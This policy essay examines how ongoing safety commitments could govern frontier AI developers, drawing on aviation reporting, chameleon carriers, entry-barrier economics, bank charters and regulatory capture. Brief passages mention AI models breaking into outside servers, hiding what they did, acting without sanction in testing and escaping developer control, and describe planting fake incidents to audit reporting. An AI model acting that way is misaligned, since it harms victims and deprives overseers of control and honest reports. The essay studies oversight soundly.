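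Aviation's voluntary reporting system does not measure safety. A rise in reports could mean more danger or more willingness to report it, and NASA warns against using the numbers to estimate how often something happens. Airlines must report accidents separately, and those reports carry no immunity. AI developers could have the same two channels, with compulsory reports for serious incidents and protected reports for near misses. But the protected reports could not then count against a developer applying for computing power.

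### Trucking companies with new names

A company can also leave a bad record behind by closing down and starting again. In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. Federal regulators had ordered the operator off the road less than two months earlier, but it had continued under another name. The GAO found in *Reincarnating Commercial Vehicle Companies Pose Safety Threat to Motoring Public* (2009) that 20 of the roughly 220 bus companies ordered out of service for unpaid fines in fiscal years 2007 and 2008, or about 9 per cent, had probably done the same.

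A second GAO report, *New Applicant Reviews Should Expand to Identify Freight Carriers Evading Detection* (2012), looked for these "chameleon" carriers by matching details such as owners' names and addresses in new applications with those of older firms. The number of new applicants with chameleon attributes rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Eighteen per cent of them were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants.

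A match does not prove that a company was hiding its past. Some of the threefold difference could also come from extra mileage, because a re-formed company may run more trucks in its first years than a true beginner. Even so, the regulator most needed to see the old records of applicants that appeared to be new. At the time, it was checking all new bus companies and household movers for links to earlier companies, but these two groups made up only 2 per cent of applicants.

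Frontier developers need too much hardware to disappear in this way, so the more likely problem is a partial change of identity. A developer facing suspension could sell its model to a new company, or its senior staff could leave together and start a rival with outside money. California's law defines affiliates as companies under common control, a definition that would not cover a rival whose founders had no remaining tie to their old employer.

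The FRONTIER Act's yearly statement would have revealed some of these changes. A privately held developer would have had to list its current owners and everyone who had held at least 5 per cent of it, or of a predecessor, in the previous five years. It would also have had to renew the statement by the date of any transfer of a frontier model. A publicly traded developer would have had to name only owners with at least half of its shares. The statement would not have had to include senior managers, although they make most of the decisions that lead to incidents.

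It would make more sense for an incident record to follow controlling owners, the executives who approved the relevant decisions, and the model itself than to follow every employee. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers often leave a company because they object to how it handles safety. If the record followed every employee, the regulator would punish people for having worked at a dangerous company, including those who tried to make it safer.

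A true newcomer has no history and no incidents, so a rule based on a low incident count would give it a perfect score, while a rule that required years of good history would keep it out. Putting newcomers at an initial disadvantage, as online markets do, would reduce the unearned benefit of having no record but make it harder for them to enter.

### Honest reporting and repair

These problems are much smaller if access depends on how a developer finds, reports and repairs its failures rather than on how many it has. The developer would commit to keeping complete records of what its models did, searching them regularly, reporting what it found by a deadline, and fixing each fault by an agreed date. It would lose access for concealing an incident or leaving a known fault unrepaired. A new developer could meet these conditions from its first day.

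Evaluators based at the company could test its reporting system in a few months, much less time than they would need to measure the true incident rate. They could plant fake incidents in the company's records, such as a transcript in which a model breaks into an outside server, and see how many the developer reports. The rule of three applies here too, with planted incidents in place of years. If the developer reports all 60 planted incidents, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 5 per cent of incidents of that kind.

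A developer could pass the test and still miss real incidents, because planted ones might be easier to find, particularly if the model in a real incident was trying to hide what it had done. The developer's staff might also learn to recognise the planted incidents and report only those. Evaluators could reduce this risk by copying the details of real cases, and by searching a random sample of transcripts themselves for incidents the developer had left out.

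Outsiders could provide another check. Both California's law and the FRONTIER Act allow the public to report incidents. Anthropic also mentions that the UK AI Security Institute published its own account of unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 during testing. If a victim or tester reported an incident and the developer did not, a regulator would have good reason to investigate.

The deadline should also depend partly on when the incident happened. A law could require developers to search each week's records within, say, 30 days, and treat a missed search as a breach even if nothing had gone wrong. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to search the records containing the Philadelphia tip by late August, instead of finding it on 28 September. Reading 9.2 million flagged transcripts takes a lot of expensive computing power, so the law would probably have to focus on models with internet access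 or other means of doing harm.

Protection for honest developers needs limits, because a company might otherwise report the same failure ten times, promise a repair each time and carry on. Aviation's five-year limit deals with a similar risk. For AI, a regulator could protect the first report of a fault but suspend the affected activity if the fault recurred after the repair date.

A very dangerous incident would require a response even if the developer had reported it within the hour. If thieves had copied a model that could help make biological weapons, or the developer could not regain control of a model, the regulator would need the power to stop further training until it understood the cause. The suspension should end when the danger does, so that the developer loses less by reporting the incident than by hiding it.

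## What entry-barrier economics predicts about new developers

A new developer could report its failures honestly from its first day but would still have to pay staff to find them. Premise 5 is that keeping some new developers out does less harm than the rule prevents. To test that, we need to know roughly how many developers a costly rule would exclude, and economists disagree even about which costs count as barriers to entry.

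### Two definitions of an entry barrier

McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement over what counts as an entry barrier to two economists. Joe Bain defined an entry barrier in 1956 as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level for a long time without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined it in 1968 as a production cost that firms entering an industry must bear but firms already in it do not.

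Bain found that industries with large factories and high capital costs also had high profits, so he counted those costs as barriers to entry. Stigler did not count them if newcomers could use the same technology, because existing firms had needed factories too. US courts have used both definitions. In 1984, one court treated the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier in a case against AT&T. Two years later, another used Stigler's definition and found no barriers in insurance.

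Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to employ 100 safety staff. Under Bain's definition, the requirement is a barrier to entry if it deters enough newcomers to let existing developers keep their prices high. Under Stigler's definition, it seems not to be a barrier, because existing developers must pay for a team too. It would become one if the law exempted existing developers or made newcomers accept extra years of inspection.

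Stigler's definition could apply even without an exemption, because today's leaders grew large before any such law existed and never had to pay for a compulsory team while they had no revenue. McAfee and Mialon's version of the definition includes costs that incumbents "have not had to incur", which arguably covers this case.

McAfee and Mialon think regulators should worry about any cost that delays entry, even if existing firms paid it too, because customers lose while they wait for competitors to arrive. Delay is most likely when a newcomer is unsure of success and could not recover its money after failing. This is a point in favour of continuing commitments over entry fees, because a developer that closes stops paying for them. Suppose a newcomer has a 20 per cent chance of lasting five years and will otherwise close after one. A safety team at $100 million a year would cost it $180 million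 on average, ignoring interest, while an entry fee of $500 million would cost it the full amount even if it closed after a year.

### How a costly rule can help those who pay it

An incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses an industry with one dominant firm and many small ones. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

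Suppose a law makes developers monitor every AI agent they run, and this adds 1 cent to the dominant developer's cost for an hour of agent work and 6 cents to its small rivals' cost. The rivals supply less, which raises the price by 3 cents, so the dominant developer earns 2 cents more on every hour it sells. It would gain much less if customers could easily do without agents or buy them from developers outside the law's reach, because the price would then hardly rise.

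A firm that tries to ruin its rivals by selling below cost loses money at once and may never get it back. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards and other government regulations as ways to do this, and note that a mandatory standard may cost the dominant firm almost nothing. They also cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement, which hurt small, labour-intensive firms more than large, mechanised ones.

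Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. The cost of monitoring agents is an example. A safety team of a set size is a fixed cost. It gives a rival already in the market no reason to sell less, but it may deter a newcomer from entering. If a rule requiring such a team costs an incumbent $100 million a year but keeps out a rival that would have taken $300 million of its profit, the incumbent is $200 million better off. It therefore has a motive to support the rule, whether or not it lobbies for it.

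### A hundred researchers or 5 per cent of spending

The size of the disadvantage depends on how the law sets the minimum. The figures below are illustrative, with each researcher costing $1 million a year.

| Rule | Developer spending $20 billion a year | Developer spending $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 safety staff | $100 million (0.5 per cent) | $100 million (50 per cent) |
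| At least 5 per cent of spending on safety | $1 billion | $10 million |

The two rules cost the same for a developer that spends $2 billion a year. A developer that spends more pays less under the headcount rule, and the larger developer in the table saves $900 million a year.

$20 billion is a low figure for a leading developer. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*), so its costs were about $23.5 billion. In the same quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which implies costs of about $17.6 billion. These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as research. At these rates, a $100 million team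 would account for less than 0.15 per cent of either company's yearly costs.

A developer that spends $200 million a year is far from the frontier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. A newcomer that hoped to catch up would have to raise tens of billions of dollars, and investors willing to pay for the computing clusters would be unlikely to refuse another $100 million for a safety team.

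The team would be a heavier burden earlier, when a company was still trying to show that it deserved the money. Anthropic's computing bill for 2023 was $433 million, and a compulsory $100 million team would have added 23 per cent to its size. Three years later, the company was spending more than $100 million a week on computing. McAfee and Mialon call a cost like this an ancillary barrier, which would not keep firms out by itself but strengthens other obstacles.

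A law can spare small companies by setting a threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would not have classed the smaller company in the table as a large developer, because its $600 million of spending over three years would have been below the $1 billion threshold. But if a 100-person minimum applied from that threshold, a developer just above it, spending about $333 million a year, would have to devote 30 per cent of its budget to the team. A developer might keep its spending just below the threshold to avoid this. Requiring 5 per cent only of spending above the threshold would remove the sudden increase in required spending at that point.

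A percentage rule also has faults. The smaller developer's $10 million pays for ten people, who may be too few to test a model for help with biological weapons, hacking and deception, and its model may be as dangerous as the larger developer's. The rule could also push up salaries, since the larger developer would need 1,000 researchers to spend its $1 billion. If pay doubled, the smaller developer's $10 million would hire only five people. Salop and Scheffman include a dominant firm's demand for scarce inputs, such as labour, among the ways it can raise its rivals' costs.

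### New banks after 2008

Regulation is not necessarily to blame when new firms stop appearing, as the example of US banking shows. From 1976 to 2009, an average of more than 130 new banks opened each year. From 2010 to 2015, only four opened in total. Congress and the regulators had introduced many new rules after the financial crisis, and critics blamed those rules for the decline.

Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, used records from about 3,100 counties to estimate how the chance of a new bank opening depended on interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. They then used the model to predict how many banks would have opened under different circumstances:

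| Economic conditions | Changes that began around 2010 | Predicted new banks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2006 | Excluded | 136 |
| As in 2013 | Excluded | 34 |
| As in 2006 | Included | 9 |

Based on the fall from 136 to 34, they conclude that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without new regulation. Low interest rates were especially hard on new banks, which have no older loans still earning higher rates.

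In the last row, the number falls by 94 per cent with a healthy economy, which suggests that regulation could have had an even larger effect. But the model represents regulation only by whether a year came before or after 2010, so this effect also includes anything else that changed around then, such as lenders' fear of another crisis. Adams and Gramlich therefore conclude that regulation alone might have caused anything from none of the decline to 93 per cent of it. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because either cause alone could have put off the same founder.

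One of the new rules resembled a continuing commitment for newcomers. In 2009 the agency that insures deposits began requiring new banks to follow their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. This change is unlikely to be the main explanation, because existing banks, which it did not affect, also became much less willing to open branches in new areas.

If few AI start-ups reach the frontier after a safety law passes, the reason may be expensive chips or nervous investors rather than the law. A government could learn more about the law's effect by introducing the requirement in different years for developers of different sizes, though the comparison would be rough with so few companies.

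### Customers who prefer a large supplier

A rule can favour large companies through their customers' choices as well as through costs. The European Union began enforcing its data-protection law, the GDPR, on 25 May 2018. Websites use outside companies to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos, and many of these vendors handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, over a connection that appeared to be a French user's, and recorded which vendors each site used.

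A week after enforcement began, the sites' connections to vendors had fallen by 15 per cent. The sites were more likely to keep the leading vendors than the small ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining the most. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except that concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3 per cent higher.

The short-term result is convincing because three-quarters of the drop in connections came within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret because the industry had been growing anyway. Regulators also fined nobody in it until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the law was not a serious threat. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so they cannot say whether the leading vendors used their position to charge more.

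Websites may have chosen large vendors partly to reduce their own legal risk, and AI customers might do the same. A hospital that builds its records system on one developer's model would suffer if that developer lost access to its clusters, so it might pay more for a supplier with a long record and a large legal team. A newcomer could lose the sale even with an excellent safety team. The threat of suspension would increase this disadvantage unless the regulator let a suspended developer keep serving existing customers with models that were safe to run.

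### Power stations that escaped the rules

The GDPR applied to large and small companies alike, but American air-pollution law openly favoured existing plants. From 1977, the New Source Review programme required new coal boilers to meet strict sulphur dioxide limits, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners made major changes to them.

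*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), a draft study of the exemption, reports that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install. Legislators expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years of use, so they thought the exemption would soon stop mattering. But more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

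Some exempt boilers might have lasted as long without the exemption, so the study compared them with boilers subject to the programme, allowing for differences in boiler characteristics and in other state and federal pollution rules. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that exemption lowered a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The study estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, and describes this calculation as rough and conservative.

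Evidence from other countries supports this. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, by Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, covers coal plants in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012 and finds that plants closed later where rules were much stricter for new plants than for old ones.

The exemption may have had less effect on how owners maintained their plants. Owners had a reason to put off improvements, since a major change could end a boiler's exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found that owners invested less at vulnerable plants when enforcement was stricter, but it found no discernible effect on emissions. This does not contradict the estimates of how long boilers lasted, because it measures the effect of stricter enforcement, not of the exemption itself.

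An AI law that covered only models trained after a certain date could similarly keep older, less safe models in use. The effect would probably be brief, since developers replace models within months. Exempting existing companies would be more harmful, because a company can last for decades. The exemption would also make the safety team an entry barrier by Stigler's definition as well as Bain's. Lawmakers could avoid this barrier more easily than any other that a commitment might create, because they would only have to apply the law to existing companies as well as new ones.

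### When scarce licences encourage caution

Entry barriers may also be useful, because they protect the profits that make the threat of exclusion effective. Economists have looked for this effect in banking, where a licence to operate is called a charter.

Deposit insurance tempts banks to gamble. Because the insurer repays depositors if a bank fails, they do not demand higher interest from a reckless one. Imagine a bank whose owners have $20 million invested in it, and which can make a loan with an even chance of earning them $60 million or bankrupting the bank. If the charter is worth C million dollars in future profits, the owners' average gain in millions is

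½ × 60 − ½ × (20 + C) = 20 − C/2

They gain on average from the gamble if the charter is worth less than $40 million, and lose if it is worth more.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that growing competition had made American bank charters less valuable, and that banks had responded by making riskier loans and holding less capital. He found that measures of bank risk rose as charter values fell. Later studies of the link have had mixed results. One difficulty is that foolish risks may lower a bank's market value, so a low value can be a result of risk as well as a cause.

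Theory is also inconclusive. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks with thinner profit margins may lend more carefully because they are closer to failure. Competition still makes these banks less stable overall, because the lower margins reduce stability more than the extra care improves it. A large rise in competition can also weaken their incentive to build up reserves. A developer under similar pressure might release its models more cautiously but cut the budget of the team that tests them.

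The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank that loses its gamble becomes insolvent and loses its charter more or less automatically, whereas a developer that cuts corners loses access only if a regulator finds out and acts.

Leading AI developers also have a lot to lose already. According to Dina, Anthropic's shares value it at $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who want a 10 per cent return on $1.4 trillion need about $140 billion of profit a year, 28 times the figure for DeepSeek. If new competitors eliminated nine-tenths of that profit, Anthropic would still have $14 billion a year at stake. A regulator therefore has little need to keep newcomers out to make exclusion a serious threat.

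These valuations rest on profits the companies have mostly not made yet. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If investors lost confidence in a developer with losses on that scale, its future could quickly become worth very little to its owners, who would then have little to lose, like the owners of the bank whose charter was worth little. A regulator worried about reckless behaviour might learn more from a developer's cash reserves than from the number of its competitors.

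### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Some people would welcome a barrier to entry because they think fewer developers would race less. Others fear that a few companies would become too powerful, or that all of them would make the same mistake. Simple probabilities show why both views are plausible. The figures in brackets are invented, and the calculations assume developers act independently.

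| Outcome | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|
| All of them keep an agreement to slow down (90 per cent likely for each) | 73 per cent | 35 per cent |
| At least one causes a serious accident in a year (2 per cent likely for each) | 6 per cent | 18 per cent |
| At least one finds a reliable way to control very capable models (20 per cent likely for each) | 49 per cent | 89 per cent |

Three developers do better on the first two rows and ten do better on the third, but all three calculations leave out something important.

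An agreement to slow down depends mainly on the leading companies, such as Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's share-sale prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. Anthropic would have the same worry about OpenAI and Google even if no start-up ever entered the market again. Keeping out newcomers helps an agreement only if one of them might otherwise catch up and refuse to join, and the cost of computing already makes catching up difficult.

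The accident figures depend on the assumption that each developer adds the same amount of danger. If three companies took over the customers of the other seven and ran as many AI agents as all ten had, accidents in everyday use might be about as common as before. Some other dangers depend on the number of companies. With three, thieves would have fewer places to steal a model from, and a regulator with 30 inspectors could send ten to each developer instead of three.

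Having more developers improves the odds of finding a good safety method only if they try different things. Even then, a company might keep its discovery secret from the others. Ten companies that train their models in the same way and hire from the same few universities may all miss the same flaw, so the start-up most worth admitting is one with an unusual approach. Such a start-up is also likely to have trouble raising money and to suffer most from a fixed cost. A government could help it without admitting another frontier developer, by giving its researchers access to existing developers' models.

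None of these figures measures the danger of concentrated power. If three companies owned all the most capable models, their owners could gain enormous influence over governments and customers. Control may also be narrower than the number of companies suggests, since Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to go on running it indefinitely through a special class of share. Concentration would also make the rule harder to enforce. A regulator that suspends one of ten developers can expect its customers to move to the others, but suspending one of two could disrupt hospitals, banks and the government, so both companies might conclude that the regulator would never do it.

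The case for deliberately limiting the number of developers is therefore weak while the leading companies are racing one another. It would be stronger if they had agreed to slow down and a newcomer threatened to break the agreement. Even then, requiring every developer to have a safety team would be a poor way to limit the number, because it would exclude the companies with the least money but not a rich, careless one.

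## Who writes and judges the rule: capture by industry and by government

A rule that keeps out poor developers but admits rich, careless ones could still be worth having if it made the rich ones safer. That depends on who decides the details. Developers know the most about the technology and have the most money at stake, while officials who can end a company's access may want things from it that have nothing to do with safety.

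### Two theories of regulation

George Stigler, who defined entry barriers as costs that only newcomers bear, also wrote the best-known account of how companies benefit from regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires the rules that govern it, and that these are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the article that he never used the phrase in it.

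Government subsidies to an industry attract new firms that want a share. Control over entry keeps the benefit with existing firms, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such control. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously, even though regulators were receiving more than 5,000 applications a year.

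Companies tend to win contests over regulation because there are few of them and each has a lot to gain, while each consumer loses a little and may not notice. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine about competition, traces this part of capture theory to the economist Mancur Olson. The argument fits frontier AI well because the United States has only five to ten frontier companies.

Stigler's evidence is less one-sided than his thesis. He found that in the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks competed less with railways, as he expected. But states also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a government that only wanted to protect its roads would have done. Politics can also favour small firms. When the federal government rationed oil imports, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they used,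 and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Stigler thought this was typical of industries with many firms, but frontier AI has few.

The main rival view is that governments often pass rules to protect the public, and companies later weaken them. A ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a middle position, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large companies, as when drug makers must prove that a new medicine works.

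The theories predict different faults in a continuing commitment. If Stigler is right, the rule will be too hard on newcomers. If the rival view is right, it will be too easy on everyone. Large developers could push in either direction whenever the regulator makes one of four decisions:

| Decision | What a developer might want to keep rivals out | What it might want to cut its own costs |
|---|---|---|
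| What counts as safety work | A fixed number of scarce specialists | A definition broad enough to cover product reliability |
| Who is covered | A threshold just below its nearest rival's size | A threshold above its own size |
| Who certifies compliance | Auditors who charge every company the same fee | Auditors it chooses and pays |
| Which lapses to forgive | No second chance for new companies | No suspension for companies with many customers |

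Both kinds of pressure have occurred in fisheries. Maine's licence holders voted to keep newcomers waiting, and Estonia's fishing companies got rid of auctions that were costing them money.

### Evidence on AI lobbying

The evidence from AI so far fits the second column of wishes better than the first. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems get attention, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the control of information.

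These counts of opinions don't show how often lobbying changed a law. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at events, using 100 news stories about the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common arguments included that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. But a company can make such an argument sincerely, and news stories rarely show whether it changed an official's mind.

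The fate of state bills suggests the same thing. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Lobbying may explain this, but cautious legislators might also have copied existing practice because they knew companies could comply.

Officials often need the companies' help even when nobody is lobbying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. A regulator that had to decide whether an experiment counted as safety research would probably ask a safety researcher, and most of those qualified to answer would work for a company with an interest in the result.

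### What the leading developers proposed

In June 2026 the three leading developers each published a plan for federal regulation: Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), and OpenAI's blueprint, which would have let developers release a model if the government missed its testing deadline.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
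| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10^25 operations to train, if they also have AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Any developer of a frontier model, with 10^26 operations as a first test | "Large" developers for audits and the most capable models for testing, with no figures |
| Recurring duties | Risk report every six months, yearly certification, regular outside evaluation | Yearly audit of procedures | Yearly audit, periodic technical assessments |
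| Who judges | Evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, and a government agency | Auditors who report in confidence to an industry-funded body | Outside auditors and government-certified assessors |
| Power to block a release | Yes, in one of several forms | Not spelled out | No |

None of them proposes a minimum for safety staff, spending or computing power. Anthropic's plan comes closest to a continuing commitment. Under one of its options, if a developer failed to publish its risk reports or complete its outside evaluations, an agency could stop it from releasing further models until it had done so. The developer could still train new models and use them internally.

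Anthropic's and Google's plans would treat a small rival differently. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, which a company spending $200 million a year could just afford. Anthropic's plan would exempt that company unless its AI revenue passed $500 million. Google's would make it a member of the new regulatory body, which the industry would fund, though Google does not say how companies would divide the cost. If each paid $20 million, the small company would pay a tenth of its annual budget, and a company spending $20 billion a year would pay a thousandth.

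The burden under Google's plan might be light at first, because the company's president of global affairs describes the audits as voluntary (Walker 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). OpenAI's plan aims to avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups", but it would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If the government's testers ran late, a start-up could release its model to the public but not sell it to a federal agency.

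Anthropic proposed to exempt small companies, and OpenAI opposed giving the government a veto over releases, which would have bound OpenAI as well as its rivals. Stigler would have expected the leading companies to ask instead for a licence that newcomers would struggle to obtain. The companies' plans still help set the agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by reserving special regulation for frontier risks, Google is helping to define which harms lawmakers treat as AI problems.

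Google's proposed body resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by US stockbrokers and supervises them under a federal agency. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal in July. He would start with voluntary testing at least 30 days before release and make it compulsory once it had proved effective. He would also encourage companies to fund safety research. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful.

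The record of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, suggests that an industry's own regulator may forgive lapses too easily. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises lawyers in securities cases, counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A former head of enforcement has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the Trump administration drafted an order for a similar self-regulatory body for AI but did not go ahead with it.

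### The argument over licensing

The fear that licences would protect existing companies is older than these plans. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The following month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered that licensing would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies. They thought this concentration could itself be dangerous, because products built on the same model share its faults.

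Supporters of licensing reply that a rule can exempt everyone below the frontier, as Anthropic's thresholds would. This answers the objection for most start-ups, but the few that hope to catch up with the leaders would have to cross the threshold while still losing money. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass a technical inspection before they fly. The comparison is a good argument for inspection but less reassuring about competition, since two companies build most of the world's large airliners. However, the cost of designing an airliner would keep that number small under any rules.

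Some opponents of a central regulator also doubt that incumbents want licences. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. It is more concerned that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, might press a regulator to slow AI down. They could do this by pushing for a continuing commitment to include duties that have little to do with catastrophic risk, much as Törbel's villagers had to supply the priest with fuel before they could use the alp.

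Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion does not depend on anyone's motives, so they may be right about the effect even if today's leading developers sincerely want to spare small rivals. Requiring a percentage of spending above a threshold would address much of their objection, but requiring a fixed headcount would confirm it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials have already used one kind of exclusion against a frontier developer in a dispute over military use of its model. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to other customers.

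The Pentagon relied on a 2018 law on the security of government technology. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use. To exclude a supplier, an agency head must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier has a right to notice and a chance to respond, though the agency can postpone both in an emergency.

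On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 law. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Anthropic's built-in restrictions on Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. A federal court in California has ruled on a parallel designation of the company.

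Anthropic also argued that the exclusion violated its right to free speech. The majority rejected this, finding that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. That reasoning has some force, since any customer may decline a product that might refuse an instruction at a critical moment. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without declaring Anthropic a security risk, and Congress seems to have had saboteurs in mind when it defined that risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

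On 13 October Anthropic asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California court's ruling on the parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

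An eligibility rule for frontier development would give officials a much stronger threat, because a developer without a computing cluster cannot turn to other customers. It could also subject a company to contradictory demands. A safety regulator might require Anthropic to keep control over how its models behave, while the Pentagon treats that control as a reason to exclude it.

### Limits on officials

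The June restrictions on new models had no published conditions, and in August the administration finished a framework for reviewing models but kept it secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often criticises the president, describes what this secrecy would allow. An administration could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other's. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Under its proposal, the president could still restrict a model temporarily, but whichever legal power officials used, they would have to disclose each restriction, companies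 could challenge it in court, and perhaps Congress could overturn it.

Disclosure works best when the criteria are specific as well as public. The 2018 law was public, but its broad definition still gave the Pentagon wide discretion. A condition such as "at least 10 per cent of research computing power goes to safety work" gives an official less to interpret than "adequate safety practices". Similarly, under Anthropic's plan, the agency could act only on a list of specified violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. However, specific criteria do little to restrain companies, because they move the argument to the drafting stage, when large developers can send the most experts. Publishing every company's suggested wording would at least let outsiders see who had asked for what.

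Courts can then check whether an official has applied the criteria honestly, but they are slow. The appeals court took 129 days to decide Anthropic's case after hearing it on 19 May. A developer that valued access at $5 billion a year would have lost about $1.8 billion if it had been shut out for that long. The law could let a developer keep its access until a court ruled, except where officials showed an imminent danger. A careless developer could then appeal simply to gain time, so the courts would need a short deadline for these cases.

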